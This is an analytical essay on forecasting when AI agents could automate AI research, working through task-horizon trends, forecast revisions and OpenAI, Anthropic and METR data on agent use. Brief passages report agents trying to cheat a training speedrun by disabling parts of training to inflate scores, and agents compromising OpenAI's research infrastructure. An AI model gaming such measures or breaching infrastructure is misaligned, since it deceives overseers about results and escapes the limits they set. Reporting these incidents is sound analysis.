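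1. AI research is digital work, made up of projects that last days to months.
2. Agents already have most of the skills such projects require. What they mainly lack is the ability to carry a project through.
3. Task horizons measure that ability.
4. Horizons will soon reach the length of research projects.
5. Agents that can carry out such projects can replace researchers and improve their own successors.

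Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *When AI builds itself*. It expects that if the horizon trend continues, agents will manage tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to build an automated research intern and then, by March 2028, an automated researcher. It claims to be making strong progress toward the 2028 goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an internal goal that the company might miss completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

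The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has used this argument to forecast dates. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The group's later forecasts use a different milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when, if forced to choose, it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

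### How well the premises hold up

AI researchers do most of their work on computers, where they read papers, write code, launch training runs and interpret the results. Their projects are probably short too, because the field moves so fast that few would still be worth finishing after a year. But the work also involves waiting, and a three-week training run would take just as long if an AI agent launched it.

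It is less clear that agents mainly lack the ability to see a long project through. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) lists software projects that agents have completed and that would each take a person weeks or months, including a web browser, a C compiler and a new version of a large game. The results were imperfect, but agents evidently can keep working on a long project when someone has specified the goal exactly.

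Research rarely comes with such a specification, because someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing. Forecasters call this judgment research taste. Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of them now treat it as the main reason AI companies still need human researchers.

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 20 experiments a month. If its researchers choose the experiments and 30% produce useful results, it gets six useful results. If agents choose the experiments and only 10% produce useful results, it gets two, even if the agents carry out every experiment perfectly. More agents wouldn't help, because the laboratory has no computing power left to run their experiments.

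Horizons also seem unlikely to measure follow-through, since they depend so much on the type of task. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts a rough horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks but thinks agents already exceed 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The October success rates on research tasks inside OpenAI imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

Some employers give applicants a week-long trial for a job that will last years, because people who do well in the trial usually do well later. Agents could already pass many of these trials, but they could do far fewer of the jobs. A short test is therefore a weaker predictor of how an agent will do in the job than of how a person will, and METR's day-long tasks are more like these trials than like an ordinary day at work.

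Agents that can complete projects wouldn't necessarily replace researchers, since someone would still have to choose the projects and decide what the results mean. But they can improve their successors without replacing anyone. After an 11-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express reports that people remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. Long-horizon autonomy may be necessary for full automation, but AI can speed up research considerably without it.

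### A worked forecast

The premise that horizons will soon be long enough is the easiest to test with numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) provides most of the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his colleague Eli Lifland settled on 4.5.

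If $h_{80}$ is today's 80% horizon, $H$ is the required one and $d$ is a constant doubling time, the wait is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_{80}}$$

The baseline below starts on 1 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours. To reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 500-fold. That takes about nine doublings, or three years at four months per doubling. Each of the other rows changes one input.

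| Inputs | Doublings | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 4 hours to 1 year, doubling every 4 months | 9.0 | March 2029 |
| Requirement of 1 month | 5.4 | January 2028 |
| Requirement of 3 years | 10.6 | October 2029 |
| Requirement of 10 years | 12.3 | May 2030 |
| Start from 2 hours | 10.0 | July 2029 |
| Start from 16 minutes, in October 2026 | 12.9 | January 2031 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9.0 | December 2028 |
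| Doubling every 5.5 months | 9.0 | May 2030 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 9.0 | June 2031 |

The date is most sensitive to the doubling time. Halving or doubling the starting horizon or the requirement moves the date by only four months, whereas halving the doubling time makes it a year and a half earlier and doubling it makes it three years later. However, people disagree about the horizons by much more than a factor of two. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years delays the automated coder by 28 months, about as much as lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven.

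The 16-minute starting value is Naam's estimate of the length of research tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time. His estimate for Google is nine minutes. But combining his starting value with Kokotajlo's one-year requirement may count the gap between benchmark tasks and real work twice. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters knew benchmark tasks might be much easier than real work of the same length. A year is longer than most coding projects take, so the requirement probably already allows for some of that difference.

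If the starting point is 16 minutes of real research, the threshold could reasonably be only a month of real research. With a four-month doubling time, agents would reach that threshold in November 2029, eight months after the baseline date. Naam's larger objection, that agents are falling ever further behind METR's trend on real tasks, concerns the doubling time. If the gap keeps growing, the automated coder could be many years away.

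METR's November 2026 data hardly change the baseline projection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, the 80% horizon starts at ten hours and reaches a working year in March 2029, the same month as in the baseline.

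### Speeding up and slowing down

In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, well before the baseline date. One likely reason is that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets AI somewhat speed up its own development before it fully automates coding. If this speedup makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, nine doublings take 24 months instead of 36, and the automated coder arrives in April 2028.

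The choice of requirement also matters less if the doublings keep getting shorter. Raising it from one year to three would add a little over two months instead of six. The doublings would shorten so quickly that even an infinite number of them would take only 40 months, so agents would meet any requirement by August 2029.

Some people expect growth in task horizons to accelerate even without automated research. They argue that going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks takes a bigger jump in skill than going from one week to ten weeks. This is plausible for people, but agents have a different mix of skills. Another argument is that a superintelligent system could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. This assumes that the current trend leads to superintelligence, which it might not. A superintelligent system might also have a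 finite horizon of thousands of years.

Growth could also slow down. The recent acceleration may have come partly from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which initially used far less computing power than the earlier stage of training. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much, AI companies can't keep expanding it at the same speed. If agents have an 80% horizon of ten hours in November 2026 and the doubling time returns to seven months, their horizon will reach a working year in May 2031.

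The required horizon is the least well-founded input. Nobody has measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and Kokotajlo cut his figure by two thirds in response to a single impressive model. In the simple calculation, that cut brings the automated coder forward by about six months, while shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings it forward by a little over 13 months. The revision to the doubling time therefore matters more, and it has better evidence behind it, though it also relies on a few noisy measurements of recent models.

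### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later, then earlier. FutureSearch, whose forecasters gave later dates from the beginning, says the *AI 2027* forecasters moved toward its position during 2025. The AI Futures Model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups beforehand. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

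*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) went much further. It forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder because it includes research taste. A company has one roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expect a company to have one in 2027, unless AI companies deliberately slow down.

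Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer an AI progress speed-up of 1.7. They used several methods to turn this and related evidence into dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of researcher uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the level of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
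| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of the first five methods starts from a task horizon. Earlier in the year, the project called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about coding automation, but it now gives more weight to direct evidence that AI is accelerating research. This shift makes the forecast less vulnerable to criticism of METR's tasks but more dependent on what happened at one company.

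Lifland and colleagues say they are very uncertain. They published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3, and workers may overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly.

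The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Even the most aggressive of the project's summer forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the runs that match it makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, those runs may match for the wrong reasons and their later predictions could be badly off. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out where the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

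Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what AI companies were reporting, instead of changing their minds so sharply after one report.

### Is a one-year horizon long enough?

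Agents might reach a one-year horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to do AI research, because those tasks are tidier than real projects. One METR researcher compared a month-long task of this kind to a new hire's first project. In 2025, he expected AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028, but he thought a 50% horizon of one year very likely wouldn't be enough for that. His best guess was that agents would have a 50% horizon of about ten years and an 80% horizon of about three years by the end of 2028.

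The 50% horizon would have to double every 3.2 months to grow from 16 hours in April 2026 to ten years by the end of 2028. That is faster than the current trend, but he expected progress to speed up as AI automated parts of research. He relied more on that speed-up and on possible breakthroughs than on any particular horizon.

If benchmark tasks are easier than real ones by a constant factor, this objection only delays automation. Requiring a ten-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon adds 13 months at the current pace. Naam's figures imply a larger correction. He calculates that METR-style horizons estimated from a general capability index are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon on real tasks for OpenAI's models, and 41 times as long for Google's. Closing that gap takes five or more doublings, or 20 to 21 months.

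The reply fails if real research contains steps that agents don't get better at as their horizons grow. An agent that is very good at running experiments but no better than before at choosing them could pass a benchmark horizon of ten years without becoming a useful independent researcher. Forecasters could test for this by running several generations of models on open-ended projects that take researchers a month. If success on these projects rises with the benchmark horizon, even from a low level, the delay is probably finite. If it stays near zero while the horizon grows tenfold, assuming that research automation requires a longer horizon won't fix the forecast.

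### Splitting long projects among agents

A one-year horizon may also be unnecessary, because people rarely do a year-long project as one continuous task. Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Dividing an hour of debugging makes no sense, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month-long software project often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments. For a project that takes years of labor, dividing the work is nearly always better.

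Most large software projects might be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In that case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Some agents would act as managers, dividing up the work and keeping records, so that no agent would need to remember the whole project. If we take "reliably" to mean 80% of the time, the task length that the forecast requires falls from 2,000 hours to 80. Agents would reach it in September 2027, a year and a half before the baseline date.

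Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the bigger picture, which written assignments don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. An agent would then need a two-month horizon just to make the plan, which moves the date to May 2028. Still, Cotra expects splitting to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people would.

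How far splitting can go depends mainly on how easily someone can check the pieces. Suppose agents divide a 2,000-hour project into 25 pieces of 80 hours and succeed at each piece 80% of the time. They check every result and try again until one passes. If every piece has to be right and failures are independent, the chance of a sound project is:

| Failures that the check misses | Chance that all 25 pieces are sound |
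|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in ten | 54% |
| Half | 5% |
| All | 0.4% |

With a perfect check, the agents need only about 31 attempts on average to get 25 good pieces. Projects with extensive tests, like the C compiler, are therefore good candidates for splitting.

Some AI research resembles the compiler. When agents try to reduce the computing power used in training, they can measure how much a model needs to reach a given score. But when they study whether a training method has made a model more honest, a result can pass every available test and still be wrong. An early mistake of this kind could mislead the agents working on all the later parts of the project.

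Splitting projects among workers also makes the horizon ambiguous. One alternative measure would compare agents with a team in which each person works for a week, then hands the project to a replacement. The team could use up to about 100 times the usual labor. Agents that match such a team half the time on year-long projects would have a one-week horizon on this measure, although their ordinary horizon would be a year. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that easily divided projects don't count as extremely hard. Agents with fairly modest horizons on either measure could have a large effect on research.

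People could also divide the work themselves. A researcher might spend two months planning a project, then hand the pieces to agents and combine the results. This would not fully automate research, but it could let people do much more of it with agents whose horizons are only a few weeks.

### Would AI research come before ordinary jobs?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI probably wouldn't automate research first. Besides reasoning abstractly, a researcher has to use a range of software, keep track of a long project, work with colleagues and adapt when something unexpected happens. An AI system with all these skills could do many other jobs, so they expected broad automation of ordinary work to come before AI dramatically accelerated research, or at about the same time.

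The accountant's job supports their point. Like a researcher, she has to ask colleagues for missing facts, notice when a number looks wrong and decide what her manager needs to know. An agent that could do a researcher's whole job would have most of the abilities it needs to close the books.

But AI companies have several advantages in using agents. They can train agents for their own research, and many of the necessary records are already in code and experiment logs. A failed experiment also usually does less harm than a wrong payment. AI companies are also willing to spend much more on agents. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which is more than a typical American accountant earns in a week. Agents could therefore transform AI research while most offices still find them too unreliable or expensive, even if the two kinds of work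 require similar skills.

Erdil and Barnett's argument is more convincing about full automation than about the first large gains. A company can reorganize research so that agents write code and run experiments while people choose the direction, which doesn't require agents with every skill a researcher has. Similarly, a firm can automate its invoice matching without an AI that could replace an accountant.

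The AI Futures Project also expects the two milestones to be close together. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They differ from Erdil and Barnett mainly in expecting automated research to cause the broader advance. If they are right, agents should become much better at research than at other remote work before they become good at everything.

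So far, agents' lead in research over ordinary office work looks small. Extending the curve for OpenAI's research tasks gives agents about a 25% chance of success on an 11.5-hour task, the median length of a project in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of those projects. The two figures come from different models, graders and types of work. The index's emphasis on design and animation also puts agents at a disadvantage, so the lead could be even smaller than these figures suggest.

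## What agents do in AI research today

The OpenAI success rates in that comparison come from two reports, published in September and November 2026, on how the company's researchers use agents. Between March and October, the rates rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Unlike METR's test results, these figures describe work that researchers wanted done, but they also rely on more guesswork.

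### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI couldn't time people on every task its researchers request or write a program to score each one, so for the September report it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels records of other agents' work. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and calculated success rates only from tasks whose outcome it could establish.

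Leaving out unclear cases could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a fifth of all tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest. The true success rate would be 37% if all the unclear tasks had failed, and 57% if they had all succeeded.

The two reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if the researcher had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The November figures include only tasks that agents completed alone. If the same proportion held in March, the 13% success rate without help would correspond to more than 26% with helped tasks included. Some researchers may have stepped in because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, not because the agent needed help.

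In September, OpenAI declared that it had an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures imply that agents working alone would complete only about a fifth of tasks that take two or three days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, which helps explain the discrepancy.

The reported improvement since March may not come entirely from better agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. A different mix of tasks could affect the result because success varies so much between types of task. The estimates below cover August to mid-October. Most come from EconoTimes and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских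 задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report. The figure for launching runs comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
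| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Suppose researchers delegated only the first and last of these, and agents never got better at either. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the delegated tasks to half, the average success rate would still rise from 36% to 52%.

Something like this may have happened. OpenAI found that agents' work on technical help and monitoring, the two types with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August. But it also found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which should lower the average success rate. OpenAI would have to give the March and October agents the same tasks to find out how much the agents had improved.

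The table also doesn't control for task length. Monitoring assignments may be shorter than coding ones, which would explain part of the difference between 79% and 25%.

### What researchers hand over

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, at list prices. The figure reached $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, when the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes the recent increase partly to more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, so useful work probably grew less than the dollar value of usage.

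OpenAI also tracks how long agents run, measured in eight-hour "workdays". Since May, this has grown from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. These figures don't measure output. An agent that spends eight hours repeating the same failed fix adds as much runtime as one that solves the problem in the same time.

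OpenAI sorted agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. We can't tell from that alone how much planning they do, because a decision to drop a research direction takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

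Some of the best evidence of delegation is a drop in requests for human help, which can be observed without a classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Agents seem to have replaced help that colleagues used to provide, which fits the agents' high success rate on technical questions.

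Researchers are running more experiments too. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for all of the increase. TechRadar reports that coding agents have cut the time needed to test some experimental tools from several days to one.

Safety incidents can also limit delegation to agents. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it confined its Astra model to more secure environments.

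When OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. Both questions are hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would cope without a tool they use all day. Still, the near-unanimous result of the second poll would be hard to explain if the agents were barely useful.

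The second poll closely resembles one of OpenAI's safety thresholds. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the first model the company has released externally at that level. An assistant like this can make a researcher much faster without being able to replace her.

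### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) credited people with every main idea. AI models had helped implement those ideas.

Pretraining researchers said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training (the later stages, which shape how a model behaves) and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, Infobae reports.

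The researchers answered from memory, and people often remember ideas that came out of a long discussion as their own, so the answers could understate what the agents contributed. They could also overstate it, because the researchers may remember an unusual suggestion that made an idea work and forget many useless ones. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it at scale.

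One pretraining researcher believed he was still better than agents at recognizing which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last. His answer is more informative than the count of ideas, because a person who chooses among an agent's suggestions may contribute more than the agent that produced them. METR's finding that its staff had no use for the evaluations models designed also suggests that researchers still have better judgment. If agents are catching up, researchers should begin to accept more of their suggestions with little change. OpenAI could measure this by recording every proposed experiment and having people judge the proposals without knowing who made them.

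### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. This assumes that the two groups of tasks take a person three and six hours on average, the midpoints of their ranges. Assuming 2.8 and 5.7 hours instead lowers the horizons only slightly, to 2.2 hours and 16 minutes.

Claude Mythos Preview's horizons on METR's tasks are roughly seven times as long (16 hours) and roughly 14 times as long (four hours), even though it is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

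Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes this comparison in more detail, giving 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

To estimate benchmark horizons, Naam converts models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR horizons. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. The converted horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, and he uses them to calculate the gaps of 33 and 41 times. He concludes that agents in real research are impressive but far less capable than influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.

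Part of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. OpenAI's researchers ask for whatever they need that day, including the inference code that agents do badly on. This is consistent with Naam's point that benchmarks select for tidy tasks, and it means that METR's number can be right for METR's tasks and still be a poor forecast of success at OpenAI.

The human times may not be comparable either. Naam acknowledges that a specialist can work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers who set METR's times. If OpenAI estimated times for a researcher who already knows the project, its tasks will look shorter than they would by METR's measure. In METR's test on its own code, newcomers took about 80 minutes longer than the maintainers on each small fix. Adding 80 minutes to the horizons from OpenAI's October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 17 minutes to about an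 hour and a half, but the 50% horizon only from 2.4 hours to 3.7. Familiarity with the project could therefore explain much of the gap for short tasks but little of it for long ones.

Researchers also make some requests that nobody could fulfill, because the instructions are ambiguous, the problem has no solution or a tool is broken. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an upward adjustment for such cases, but the simple curve above doesn't. Suppose a fixed share of requests at every length is impossible. Dividing OpenAI's success rates by the share that is possible and fitting the curve again gives the horizons for the possible tasks:

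| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 min | 2.4 h | 13 min | 17 min |
| 10% | 63 min | 3.2 h | 16 min | 28 min |
| 20% | 76 min | 4.4 h | 21 min | 46 min |

Correcting for impossible requests makes a large difference to the 80% horizon. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing from its 80% horizon without the correction. The 80% horizon hardly grows between March and October if we assume that no requests were impossible, but it more than doubles, at a rate of one doubling every six months, if we assume that a fifth were.

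That is still slower than the four months on METR's chart, but no longer close to a standstill. Naam says that uncertainty about such requests doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. He also uses more of OpenAI's data than the two points behind this table, so the table shows only that his claim of a growing gap is sensitive to the correction, not that the claim is wrong. Poor estimates of task length could also make the 80% horizon too short. If OpenAI's classifier often labels long tasks as short and short tasks as long, the success rates of the two groups will look too similar and the fitted curve will be too flat.

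Even fairly generous corrections leave a gap between agents' horizons on benchmarks and in research work. If a fifth of requests are impossible and insiders save 80 minutes per task, agents at OpenAI have an 80% horizon of about two hours by METR's standard. Naam's converted benchmark figure is about four times as long. He seems right that forecasters shouldn't apply METR's horizons directly to research work. Testing his larger claim, that agents are falling further behind, would require data on the same tasks, or at least the same mix of tasks, over a longer period.

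### The share of work that Claude leads

Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's figures, though it has published two simpler measures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This doesn't measure how much of the research Claude did, because a researcher can design an experiment and have Claude write all the code for it.

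The other measure is meant to cover the research itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. According to Infobae, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, and the 26% figure measures delegation as this report defines it.

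Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The ratings may overrate Claude, as the Remote Labor Index's automated judge overrated GPT-5.5, or they may leave out guidance that people gave in conversations outside the record. If people from outside the company separately rated a sample of the tasks, their ratings would show how far off Anthropic's are.

OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks researchers chose to give agents, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, so the two can't be compared directly. If researchers delegated 40% of their work and agents succeeded at 65% of it, agents would complete 26% of the total. If the researchers then stopped delegating the tasks agents usually fail, the success rate would rise and the share of work done by agents would fall slightly, even though the agents hadn't changed.

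### Tests on research problems

One advantage of outside tests is that researchers can't change the task halfway through. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and people may judge an alternative answer to their own question more strictly than a stranger would. But the result fits OpenAI's experience that agents help more with carrying out research than with deciding what is worth concluding.

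METR has also tested whether agents can make research cheaper. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. Unlike a task horizon, the measure includes the cost of running the agent and the experiments, and it counts partial progress.

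METR estimated how much work it takes to speed up AI training by studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

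The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The six models METR tested had expenditure horizons ranging from zero to $3,300.

At $3,300, the best agent and a person would each achieve a gain of about 1.3%. With $10,000, a person would achieve about 4% by METR's estimate, far more than any of the agents did. The agents found some cheap improvements and then mostly ran out of good ideas, while people kept making progress if they spent more. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but he considered most of them just changes to settings. He praised one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5.

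The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it ended. That would have improved the score without producing a useful method. Speedruns are among the easiest AI research to check, because anyone can measure how long training takes. If agents look for shortcuts even there, a researcher who delegates work with a vaguer goal has to spend more time checking it.

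The dollar figures are much less reliable than this pattern. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the comparison may be unfair to the agents because they started after people had already found most of the large improvements. If the $2,500 average includes earlier and easier gains, a person starting from the same record would probably have to spend more for the next 1%. An expenditure horizon also rises when agents get cheaper, even if their ideas don't improve.

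The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so its tests don't show what the models in OpenAI's October data could do. The tests also leave out the most common arrangement, in which a researcher chooses the ideas and agents try them out. In principle, this should beat both the person and the agent alone, because the researcher can use agents only where they are more cost-effective, but METR has sometimes found that people did worse with AI than without it. METR thinks an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative, but such an experiment is hard to organize.

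## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Without such an experiment, estimates of how much agents speed up AI research have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the amount of code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021 to 2024. That doesn't mean Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

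- Code written is how much code researchers and their agents produce.
- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher gets done in a given time.
- The AI progress speed-up is the factor by which AI use raises the rate at which new models improve.

Researchers who produce eight times as much code become less than eight times as productive, because they do more than write code. AI progress speeds up by even less, because it also requires computing power.

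Researcher uplift also has several meanings. Here an uplift of 4 means that a company would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI tools and staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Measuring uplift by how many extra employees the company would need to replace the AI would give a higher number, because adding staff achieves less than speeding up the existing staff by the same factor. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI also tends to give a higher number, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

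### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer the uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold increase in code. He treats research output $Y$ as a combination of code, $q_c$, and everything else a researcher produces, $q_o$. In the simplest version,

$$Y = q_c^{\,w}\,q_o^{\,1-w}$$

where $w$ is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor $M$ and the rest stays the same, the uplift is $U = M^w$. Kwa sets $w$ to one half, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

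This formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The real elasticity is unknown, so Kwa also used a more general version. If $g$ is how much more code a researcher produces per hour of coding, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity, then

$$U = \left[w\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-w)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

With $M$ fixed at 8, each elasticity gives one value for $g$ and one for the uplift:

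| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because the speed of coding and the time spent on it offset each other. At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much. At a high elasticity, they code almost all day, so a smaller gain per hour is enough. The match is so close partly by luck, since the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

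An elasticity of zero means that researchers must combine code and other work in fixed proportions. Suppose every experiment takes an hour of coding and an hour of other work. If coding took no time, a researcher could spend her whole week on the other work and run twice as many experiments, which would require only twice as much code. In general, the amount of code can't rise by more than a factor of $1/(1-w)$. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, as long as researchers write only the code they need. Someone who still believes that other work is a strict bottleneck could instead conclude that much of the new code is useless.

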